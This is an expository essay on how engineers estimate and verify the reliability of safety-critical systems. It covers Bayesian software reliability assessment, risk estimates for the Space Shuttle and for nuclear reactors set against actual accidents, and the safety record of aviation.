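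Several versions of a program may still be better than one. According to Daniels and Tudor, Les Hatton analyzed Knight and Leveson's data and found that three versions with a majority vote were about five to nine times more reliable than one. A second version can also help where stopping is safe. If the two programs controlling the wing flaps of an Airbus A310 disagree for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. Swedish railways had a similar system, in which disagreement turned the signals red. Such systems can detect a fault in one program without identifying which program is right, but they will miss a mistake that both make in the same way.

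### An even chance

The 3/T bound leaves out everything engineers know about a program apart from its test record. In the Bayesian approach, an assessor starts with a prior, which states how probable she thinks each possible failure rate is, and updates it when she sees the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor who knows almost nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without failure, her probability that the program will run another $t$ hours without failure is

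$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The first factor inside the integral is the probability of surviving $t$ hours at rate $\lambda$, and the rest is how plausible she now finds that rate. The integral equals one half when $t$ equals $t_0$, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million. She would have to watch it run for a billion hours before she could give it an even chance of running for another billion.

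Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers nearly always know something about how a program was made. So they asked how confident an assessor would have to be before testing. In their example, the assessor has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. She must have put that chance at nearly 46 per cent before the test began, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

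That confidence could come from a good development method, but the evidence for this is also limited. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all $n$ of its previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, her probability that it will succeed next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, she would still give the next program a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Usually nobody knows whether the earlier programs were that reliable.

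Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were by operating very many of them, and could not have established this by testing beforehand.

### The probability of perfection

Software does not wear out, so a program with no faults that could cause a failure has a failure rate of zero. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, therefore argue that careful design and checking are evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that a program has no such faults. The usual alternative is to treat good practice as evidence that the failure rate is below some particular number, such as one failure in 10 million hours. It is hard to see why good practice would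 point to that number, since engineers who search for faults and remove them are trying to eliminate failures altogether.

This approach makes a clean test much more informative. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a program is fault-free. She has no idea how often it would fail if it did have a fault, so she calls that probability $x$ per demand. The program then handles $k$ demands without failing. Her probability that it will handle another $k$ is

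$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1(1-x)^{2k}}{0.9 + 0.1(1-x)^{k}}$$

If $x$ is large, a faulty program would already have failed, so this one is almost certainly fault-free. If $x$ is tiny, even a faulty program will probably pass again. The worst case is in between, where a faulty program had a roughly even chance of passing the test. In that case the formula gives 97.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the assessor who knew almost nothing.

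Choosing the worst case in this way is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend and calculates the lowest confidence compatible with them. In the example, her confidence never drops below 90 per cent, however many future demands the program must handle. No realistic amount of testing could give her that assurance under the 3/T bound.

The result depends heavily on her starting with 90 per cent confidence that the program is fault-free. If she starts with only 10 per cent, the worst-case probability that it handles another $k$ demands without failure is 48 per cent. A single failure would show that the program has a fault, and since she assumed nothing about how often a faulty program fails, her guaranteed confidence would drop to zero. To avoid this, she would need some evidence that the program is reliable even if it has faults.

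Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the worst case for more detailed beliefs. They compared an assessor who considers all failure probabilities equally plausible with cautious ones, who agree with her only about the probabilities of three broad ranges. All want about 99 per cent confidence that the software will handle its next 46 demands:

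| Failures seen | Total tests needed, all values equally plausible | Total tests needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,000 to 47,000 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,000 to 63,000 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 76,000 to 86,000 |

The worst-case figures vary with where the assessor draws the boundaries between the ranges. With no failures, she needs roughly ten times as many tests as the earlier figure of 4,602. That smaller figure therefore depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which an assessor would find hard to justify. For some choices of range, no number of successes after a single failure will be enough. Salako and Muhammad also accept that ultra-high reliability often remains impossible to demonstrate, because an assessor would need strong prior beliefs and would have to justify them.

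### When past runs mislead

All these calculations assume that future use will resemble the test. Daniels and Tudor think this is usually false for software, and that engineers should not treat a program's runs like tosses of a coin. Coin tosses are independent, but most programs store information from one run to the next, so earlier runs can affect later ones. Suppose a program adds one to a counter on every run and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows, on run 65,536. Testers who stopped one run earlier would have seen only successes, yet the next run is certain to fail.

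A program's environment can also change. A program that mishandles leap days could run without failing from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. Testing a million copies for one hour each would not find this fault unless someone set the clocks to 29 February, and an engineer who thinks of doing so has already thought of the failure mode. Testing can reveal failures nobody has listed, but only under conditions that occur in the test.

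Daniels and Tudor conclude that coin-toss models are fundamentally flawed for most software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) offers an alternative, which is to include doubt about whether test runs are independent in the calculation. In one example, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that a program fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and she wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. If she is certain that the test runs are independent, every success increases her confidence. If she allows some chance that successes come in long streaks, her worst-case confidence rises at first and then starts to fall.

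It is reasonable for confidence to fall, because a program that fails once in 100,000 demands should eventually fail during testing. If it passes many millions of tests, the assessor may suspect that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures. A few isolated failures can support more confidence than none, because they are evidence that the results do not all come in one long streak.

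If the program might be fault-free, an endless run of successes is no longer suspicious, and her confidence keeps rising, but only towards a ceiling. With 70 per cent confidence in perfection and a 10 per cent probability of such streaks, for example, the ceiling is about 87.5 per cent. More tests of the same kind won't raise the ceiling, so she would have to find out whether the tests are any good.

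### Modest targets

Engineers often need much less reliability than one failure in a billion hours. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the example of a program that is allowed to fail on one demand in a million. About 4.61 million successful tests are enough to support that failure rate at 99 per cent confidence. His test system ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so 32 cores could finish in under eight minutes.

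He argues that even a rough estimate is useful because engineers otherwise put an invented one into the fault tree. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails one time in 100,000 and the backup one time in 100. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, C looks like the main danger, and they would work on improving C. But if the evidence supports only a failure rate of one in 100 for the program, the program and backup fail together one time in 10,000, ten times as often as C.

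Ashmore concedes that continuously running software is much harder to test. For a limit of one failure in a million hours, the same formula requires 4.61 million hours of testing, or about 526 years with one copy. A program that only has to detect a dangerous condition and request a shutdown may be easier to test. If the condition can arise in only a few million ways, testers can try them all and confirm that the program requests a shutdown whenever it should, although it might also request one when none is needed.

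Faster computers have made large simulated tests much easier to run since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this in 2011, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more. The simulator may differ from the real equipment, and the program that checks the answers may itself be wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the checking program misses a certain kind of failure, running a billion tests instead of a million does not reduce that chance.

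They also denied having set a universal limit. Other writers had said they believed nobody could support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They replied that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that it would be "absurd" to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system and to an air traffic control network.

Regulators can limit how reliable software is assumed to be. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed more protection, its designers had to add separate safety systems. This avoids relying on a number that nobody can check, although the designers then have to show that the systems are independent. In 2011, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had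 to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier.

The committee that wrote aviation's software standard, DO-178, set no numerical failure rate because it did not trust the available ways of estimating one. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that the standard's development process fell far short of providing the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor reply that it has worked. By 2021 there were about 27,000 commercial jets in service, and in nearly 30 years no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements. They recommend mathematical proof of programs, backed up by tests. (Tudor's company sells a proof tool.)

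Their record is good evidence that the process generally produces reliable software. But it became available only after decades of flying, and it leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because its software, as the requirements specified, delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheel struts carried weight.

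## Spacecraft and reactors since 1986: risk estimates against outcomes

The US Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights, or about one in 68, killed all seven people aboard. *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke up during its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. In 1981 NASA assured the public that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

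### Managers and engineers

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights. The chance of at least that many losses was about one in a million on the managers' estimate and 39 per cent on the engineers'.

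NASA managers offered almost no calculation to support their estimate, arguing that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters. Feynman thought a failure rate of about 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket of this kind, and that great care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100.

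Other people made estimates too, and Benjamin and colleagues list them:

| Year | Chance of losing the crew | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgment |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Greater use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Risk assessment of parts of the Shuttle |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995, unpublished |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessments after both accidents |

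Two losses are too few to show which of the later estimates was best, because they are compatible with any constant rate between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 560. But they are strong evidence against the 1982 estimate and, for practical purposes, rule out the managers' figure.

### O-rings and foam

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's boosters. On *Challenger*'s last flight, launched on a very cold morning, hot gas escaped past the rings in one joint and led to the rupture of the main fuel tank. Engineers had already found eroded rings after earlier flights. On one flight, a ring had eroded to a third of the depth that caused failure in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor,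 even though it is still standing.

Feynman found the same habit among the people certifying the main engines. The original rule was that two samples had to run without failure for twice as long as the certified time. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit, and counted a blade as failed only if it broke completely. In later tests, blades cracked after 1,150 seconds.

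*Columbia* was lost because a piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the front edge of a wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. Foam had hit the Shuttle on many earlier flights. Engineers had a model for predicting the damage, but nobody had properly checked the model over the full range of flight conditions.

According to Benjamin and colleagues, people in both cases had underestimated a known danger, largely because earlier flights had returned safely. Because the danger was already known, a longer list of failure modes would not have saved either crew.

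The Shuttle also had unlisted failure modes, even in its software, whose checks Feynman thought were of the highest quality. When *Challenger* was lost, the main flight software still had more than 300 undiscovered faults, according to Orr (2015) in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. Orr, who had worked on checking that software, describes several that could have killed a crew.

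Astronauts found a fault in the Shuttle's software during a simulation in September 1981, after the Shuttle had already flown once. If the third main engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second, all four main computers locked up together because they ran the same program. A fifth computer with separate software took over. Another fault affected the timing of the commands that release the boosters. In June 1984 an engine problem stopped a launch six seconds before liftoff, and engineers then found that the flight would have had about a 1 in 6 chance of triggering this fault. They corrected it before the Shuttle flew in August.

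### One in twelve

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final risk model to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been throughout its history. The model included everything engineers had learned in 30 years, so the estimates rely on hindsight. Orr gives Hamlin's figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last, in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the first figure from the same model.

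The risk hardly changed during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after *Challenger* cut it by about 40 per cent. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, to comply with a government directive, and debris strikes increased enough to raise the total risk by about 80 per cent. Changes after *Columbia* reduced it by about 35 per cent.

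If the risk really was 1 in 12 per flight at the start, the Shuttle had only a 12 per cent chance of making its first 24 flights without a loss. Officials had taken those flights as evidence of safety, but they had probably been lucky.

The Shuttle's real risk, 1 in 12, could have been estimated roughly at the time, but not exactly. None of the early estimates was that high, but the 1983 estimate was within a factor of three, and anyone who compared the Shuttle with other rockets could have known that 1 in 100,000 was far too low. The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time," in an interview reproduced by collectSPACE, but this is true only of the exact figure.

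A reconstruction like this also includes only the failure modes that engineers eventually discovered, through accidents or analysis. If the Shuttle had another fatal weakness that no one discovered, even the final model would have left it out.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Three months after *Challenger*, on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Its operators were running a test at low power and had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reaction going. In this type of reactor, the power rises when the cooling water boils. The rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends, which displaced water as they moved in, so a shutdown could increase the power at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the power surged.

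Soviet engineers had noticed the effect of the rods at another reactor of the same type in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it. The operators at Three Mile Island had also been unaware of a problem that others had already identified.

Three reactors were running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. They shut down as designed. The earthquake cut off outside electricity, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled generators, switchboards and, at some reactors, the batteries. The fuel in all three reactors that had been running melted over the next few days.

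This was a common-cause failure on a larger scale than the two pumps with one power supply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If all this happens independently, the plant loses all its power once in

$$20 \times 50 \times 50 = 50{,}000 \text{ years}$$

If an earthquake and flood also disable everything together once in 1,000 years, the plant will lose all power about once in 980 years. Neighbouring reactors will lose power in the same hour, although an analyst who treats them as independent would conclude that three could practically never melt down together. At Fukushima, one air-cooled generator kept working, and the operators used it to save the two newest reactors.

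The Fukushima accident was also a failure that people had thought of and discounted. The tsunami was about 14 metres high, and the plant's owner, Tepco, had prepared for about six. In 2008 Tepco's own engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers doubted the calculation's assumptions and asked for more study.

### Counting core melts

By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, and Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in which the core melted: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate of one per 20,000 that Rasmussen's team had predicted for US plants.

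The German reactor-safety organisation GRS gives the number of reactors now in operation as 415, from the database of the International Atomic Energy Agency. If about that many ran in each year from 2013 to 2025, the total has reached roughly 20,500 reactor-years, with no further melts. The rate then depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,800 |
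| Melted reactors | 5 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Melted reactors, without Chernobyl | 4 | 1 in 5,000 |

The last two rows also leave out the operating years of Chernobyl's reactor type, roughly 600. (Benjamin and colleagues describe the Fukushima melts as two reactors and a pool of spent fuel, but it is now clear that the fuel melted in three reactors and not in the pool.)

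The NRC's benchmark for core damage is about one event per 10,000 reactor-years. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recommended the same figure for existing plants and one per 100,000 for new ones. Plants' own risk assessments often estimate a few per 100,000. At the NRC's benchmark rate, the world would have had about two core melts by now, which is close to the number of accidents but well below the number of reactors that melted.

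A limit per reactor-year applies to each reactor, so it should be compared with the number of reactors that melted, and Fukushima should count as three. But one tsunami caused all three melts, so treating them as independent would make the statistical evidence look much stronger than it is. If Rasmussen's figure of one in 20,000 were correct for the whole world, the chance of at least three accidents in this period would be about 9 per cent, which is weak evidence against his estimate. The chance of at least five independent melts would be 0.4 per cent, which seems to be strong evidence against it only because the calculation ignores the common cause at Fukushima.

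Leaving out Chernobyl is reasonable when estimating the risk of a modern water-cooled reactor, since those reactors do not gain power when their water boils. It is much less reasonable when testing forecasts. Engineers fix the cause of every major accident, so the same reasoning could exclude every one and leave a record of zero accidents.

The count also depends on the definition of a core melt. Small parts of the core melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding those three events to the three accidents would double the rate.

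Statistical estimates also differ on whether reactors have become safer. Benjamin and colleagues note that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. That is a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years, ten times Rasmussen's estimate. Since then there has been one accident in about 16,500 reactor-years. The lower rate may reflect a large improvement in safety, because operators everywhere changed their training and equipment after both accidents. But if the rate had never changed, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least two of the three accidents fell in that early period. If each melted reactor is counted separately, the later rate is one per 5,500 reactor-years, and the improvement is less than threefold.

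Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. Rasmussen's team had not allowed for the misleading instruments at Three Mile Island, and the operators' actions at Chernobyl were outside the scope of the risk analyses of the time. This leaves one accident from known causes in 15,000 reactor-years, close to Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000. It suggests that analysts can estimate reasonably well the risk from the failures they include, and that most of the error comes from failures they leave out. The agreement is only weak evidence, though, because it depends on a single accident and on deciding afterwards which causes were known.

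### Completeness uncertainty

The NRC calls doubt about missing risks "completeness uncertainty". In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain what a plant's owner should do about known omissions. Suppose the owner wants permission to change a maintenance schedule, but its risk assessment does not cover earthquakes. The owner can extend the assessment, narrow the request so that earthquakes are irrelevant to it, or show that the missing risk is too small to matter.

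Sometimes this takes one sentence, as with avalanches at a desert site. Otherwise the owner can make a bounding calculation by assuming the worst credible outcome. For fires in one room, the owner might assume that every fire destroys everything in the room and that no sprinkler works. If a fire starts there once in 10,000 years, and losing the whole room would lead to a core melt one time in 1,000, the omitted risk of a core melt is at most one in 10 million per year.

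The owner is not allowed to dismiss a hazard just because the plant meets its design requirements. Meeting the requirement would have been the wrong test at Fukushima, because the requirement was too low.

NRC staff review an application more closely as its calculated risk approaches the limit. The review is lightest if the average estimate is about a tenth of the limit or less. If the estimate is close to the limit, staff expect extra precautions and will probably audit the risk assessment. With a tenfold margin, a plant would stay within the limit even if its true risk were several times higher than calculated. However, the NRC does not require this margin, and Drouin and colleagues do not present it as an allowance for missing failure modes.

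The NRC relies on general safety margins and monitoring to protect against unrecognised failures, and makes no allowance for them in the calculated risk. Risk assessments also usually leave out ageing and organisational problems, because analysts do not agree on how to model them. This is a serious gap, since organisational problems contributed to the Shuttle losses.

### NASA's multiplier

Benjamin and colleagues propose quantifying the risk that estimates miss. They argue that engineers routinely keep a reserve for weight, cost and schedule, so it is odd to keep none for safety. The final costs of Apollo, the Shuttle and the Hubble telescope were between 3 and 4.6 times the first estimates, and Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the same optimism and time pressure affect risk estimates. In their report for 2014, NASA's safety advisers similarly asked for a "healthy margin" between the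 calculated risk of the agency's next crewed rocket and the highest acceptable risk.

To estimate the margin, Benjamin and colleagues removed from Hamlin's reconstruction what engineers had learned from the two accidents. Just before *Challenger*, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted, so the missing risk was about four times the known risk.

Across 19 families of rockets, about 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 per cent of all launches. For the rockets studied in detail, the probability of failure halved roughly every 40 flights early on, as engineers found and fixed problems. Cross and Vesely say in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments miss this pattern because they typically describe a mature rocket, from which testing and early flights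 have already removed many of the faults.

If the missing risk is $M$ times the known risk, and the highest acceptable risk is $P_{\text{limit}}$, the calculated risk must satisfy

$$P_{\text{calculated}} \le \frac{P_{\text{limit}}}{1 + M}$$

Benjamin and colleagues suggest values of $M$ for different circumstances. The last column applies them to a limit of one lost crew in 100 flights:

| Circumstances | M | Calculated risk must be below |
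|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and a steady failure rate | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety put first | 1 | 1 in 200 |
| Moderate time pressure, or new technology with good management | 2 | 1 in 300 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule as important as safety | 4 | 1 in 500 |
| New technology far beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, safety put last | Up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

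Suppose analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 300 for a new spacecraft in the fourth row. The spacecraft easily meets the standard without a margin, but adding one raises the estimated total risk to 5 in 300, or 1 in 60, which does not meet the standard.

The risk missing from an estimate is a multiple of the known risk, rather than a fixed amount, because many remedies reduce both. After the loss of *Columbia*, for instance, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and these inspections could also reveal damage from meteoroids and space debris.

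### Margins for new technologies

The multipliers are clearly better than implicitly assuming that unknown failure modes add no risk, but they rest on very few cases. The values for new systems come mainly from four vehicles: the Delta, the Atlas, the Shuttle and the Soviet Soyuz family. Nobody did risk assessments for the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the flight record. Other researchers have applied different statistical methods to the same launches and estimated significantly higher or lower initial failure rates.

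A multiplier also depends on a realistic initial estimate. The Shuttle's actual loss rate was nearly 1,500 times the managers' estimate, so even the largest value of $M$ would have left the estimate far too low. If careless analysts overlook half the known risk, the calculated risk and the allowance for missing risk are both halved, and the spacecraft looks twice as safe. Benjamin and colleagues guard against this by requiring a full risk assessment whose results are consistent with those for similar systems with long operating records.

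The method therefore does not work for a technology without such relatives, because there would be no evidence that a multiplier of four was a better choice than 40.

Feynman had made a simpler allowance for the Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so that is 1 in 500 per engine per flight, and he would not accept a lower figure for the whole mission however good the calculations looked. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, and if the risk was 1 in 500 per flight, the chance of that record was 76 per cent. Analysts can't shrink this allowance by leaving failure modes off their list. But it needs a history of surprises, which Feynman had because the engines had failed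 on test stands, where no crew was at risk.

Rocket builders could learn from repeated failures because the rockets they lost were mostly uncrewed. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches failed. Reactor designers cannot learn this way, and some of them are now proposing reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt, which have far fewer years of operating experience than water-cooled ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first published guidance on acceptable risk assessments for such reactors in 2022, for trial use. The revised version, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), came out in August and is still for trial use.

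## Aviation since 1988: why accidents became rare

Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). The accidents killed 394 people on board. Many of the other accidents hurt nobody, because IATA also counts accidents in which the damage costs more than $1 million to repair. It has not raised that threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now enter the count, and safety has improved somewhat more than the count shows.

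Fatal accidents are now so rare that the rate for a single year means little. Between 2021 and 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million between 2012 and 2016. The British officials who devised the one-in-a-billion limit estimated that in the 1960s severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. If the average flight lasts two hours, the current rate is about one fatal accident in 11 million hours. The definitions differ, but the rate has probably fallen at least tenfold.

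Those officials wanted failures of aircraft systems to cause at most one severe accident in ten million flight hours. Assuming two hours per flight, airlines flew about 77 million hours in 2025, so this limit would have allowed about eight such accidents. Eight fatal accidents happened that year from all causes, and aircraft systems normally account for only a minority. The industry is therefore doing better than the officials intended. Nobody can yet check the limit for each individual failure this way, because the world's airliners would need 39 years at the current rate to fly 3 billion hours.

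### Downer's question

In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), the sociologist John Downer asks how this record is possible, given that regulators have to approve a new airliner based on short tests and calculations about redundancy.

Downer objects that a test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody can list all those ways. For instance, manufacturers test jet engines by firing birds into them from a cannon, using freshly killed birds because thawed ones are too dry. Engineers still argue about which species to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. The calculations have a similar weakness, since birds fly in flocks and one flock can hit both engines.

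Such mismatches hardly matter for a machine that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. If it is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, engineers also have to anticipate conditions that are 100,000 times rarer, and missing any one of them could make the estimate wrong. Airliners in service have mostly been as reliable as the calculations predicted, even though Downer concludes that engineers should be unable to build an aircraft this reliable or to know that they had built one.

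### Aloha Airlines 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the cabin roof and walls tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane on Maui, and everyone else on board survived, 65 of them with injuries.

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, traces the accident to the epoxy that Boeing used, along with rivets, to join overlapping sheets of aluminium on early 737s. The epoxy came on a tape that workers had to keep cold until they used it. If the tape was too cold, water condensed on it and weakened the bond, and if it was too warm, the epoxy began to set early. Even good epoxy tended to stick to the oxide on the surface rather than to the metal.

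Salt water got between the sheets where the bond failed. The metal corroded, which pushed the sheets further apart. The rivets then had to carry loads that the glue should have spread over the whole joint, and fatigue cracks grew from the rivet holes. This aircraft had made 89,680 flights, most under half an hour.

Boeing had expected some cracks and designed the cabin to survive them. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn sideways, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out gradually. The design allowed for a crack 40 inches long, about what engineers expected a broken engine blade to cause.

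The straps could redirect a single crack if the metal beyond them was sound. But on the Aloha aircraft, small cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivet holes in the same joint. When some of them joined, the tear ran past the straps because the metal ahead was already cracked. Boeing had pressurised a test section 150,000 times without finding fatigue cracks, but unlike the Aloha aircraft, that section had sound glue and had not spent 19 years in sea air.

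### Epistemic accidents

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold. Here, the belief was that a crack in the skin would open a small flap before it could destroy the cabin. He thinks such accidents are unavoidable because engineers can't check every belief on which a design depends.

Engineers can learn more from epistemic accidents than from Perrow's normal accidents. A normal accident comes from a chance combination of small faults, so it is unlikely to happen again and teaches engineers little about the design. The false belief behind an epistemic accident will keep causing accidents until someone corrects it, and correcting it makes every similar aircraft safer. Downer also expects more epistemic accidents in highly innovative designs, which depend on more untested beliefs.

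Whether the belief about the 737 was still reasonable in 1988 is debatable. US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme. Aloha replied that it had complied with the rules and that its maintenance was not unusual. The danger was partly known, since engineers already knew about the bad glue and the cracks, and a corroded 737 had broken up over Taiwan in 1981, killing 110 people. But engineers had overlooked that many small cracks could join up and make the straps ineffective, and Downer's description seems right for this part of the accident.

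The industry learned from it. Since 2011, US rules have required manufacturers to set a limit on an airliner's flights or hours, within which they have shown that its structure will stay free of such widespread cracking.

### Downer's explanation

Downer argues that regulators in practice judge a new airliner's reliability by how earlier airliners have performed, rather than by tests and models. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm and assume that the new airliner will perform about as well. This works because airliners change slowly. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airframe for about 70 years. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large savings in weight and fuel.

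Large fleets then reveal rare failures, and investigators sometimes search the ocean floor for years to explain them. The lessons are often very specific, such as how a certain arrangement of rivets cracks in damp, salty air. That lesson is useful for the next aircraft only if it has similar rivets, which is another reason to keep designs stable.

Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, which had a new wing shape, new alloys and twice the speed of other airliners. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before one crashed near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. This may be true, but one crash is weak evidence. If Concorde's true rate had been one fatal accident per million flights, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident in 50,000 flights. The crash also began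 with a burst tyre, and Concorde tyres had failed dozens of times before, so the airlines had some warning.

Stable designs are also hard to identify in advance. Downer treats composite airframes as a cautious step, but he cites research by Slayton and Spinardi in which many aviation engineers called them a radical innovation. If people decide afterwards that the safe changes were small and the dangerous ones radical, no evidence could disprove the theory.

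### Other explanations

By the British estimate, aircraft systems caused only a tenth of severe accidents in the 1960s, so most of a tenfold decline in accidents must have come from fewer crew errors, collisions with terrain and similar accidents. Better training, warning equipment and air traffic control are plausible reasons.

IATA's figures also suggest that a great deal depends on who operates the aircraft and where:

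| Home region of airline | Jet accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 | Accidents per million flights, all aircraft, 2021–2025 | Investigations completed, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Asia | 0.14 | 0.18 | 67% |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 0.77 | 2.26 | 81% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.85 | 1.01 | 67% |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.00 | 0.99 | 68% |
| Europe | 1.16 | 1.11 | 75% |
| North America | 1.21 | 1.33 | 78% |
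| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.25 | 2.02 | 60% |
| Africa | 5.37 | 9.37 | 19% |

African airlines had 38 times as many jet accidents per flight as those in North Asia, although airlines everywhere buy jets mostly from Boeing and Airbus. Some of the gap may reflect older aircraft or poorer runways, and the ratio is imprecise because North Asia averaged only about one accident a year. Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest. Well-run airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, so this difference doesn't prove that audits prevent accidents.

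These figures are compatible with a narrower version of Downer's claim, that stable designs and service experience explain why the aircraft themselves so rarely fail. Some of the improvements cited as rival explanations also resulted from accident investigations. For example, US regulators began to require ground proximity warnings after an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974. Engine makers improve their engines largely by finding and correcting faults that appear in service.

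The table gives less support to the idea that each country learns from its own accidents. The former Soviet states complete the most investigations but have the second-highest overall accident rate. But a manufacturer can apply a lesson from one country to its aircraft everywhere. Worldwide, states completed only 63 per cent of the required investigations between 2019 and 2023, so the industry probably misses some lessons.

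Downer argues that regulation alone does not explain the safety record of airliners, because US reactors also have a dedicated regulator that uses similar calculations but have not matched that record.

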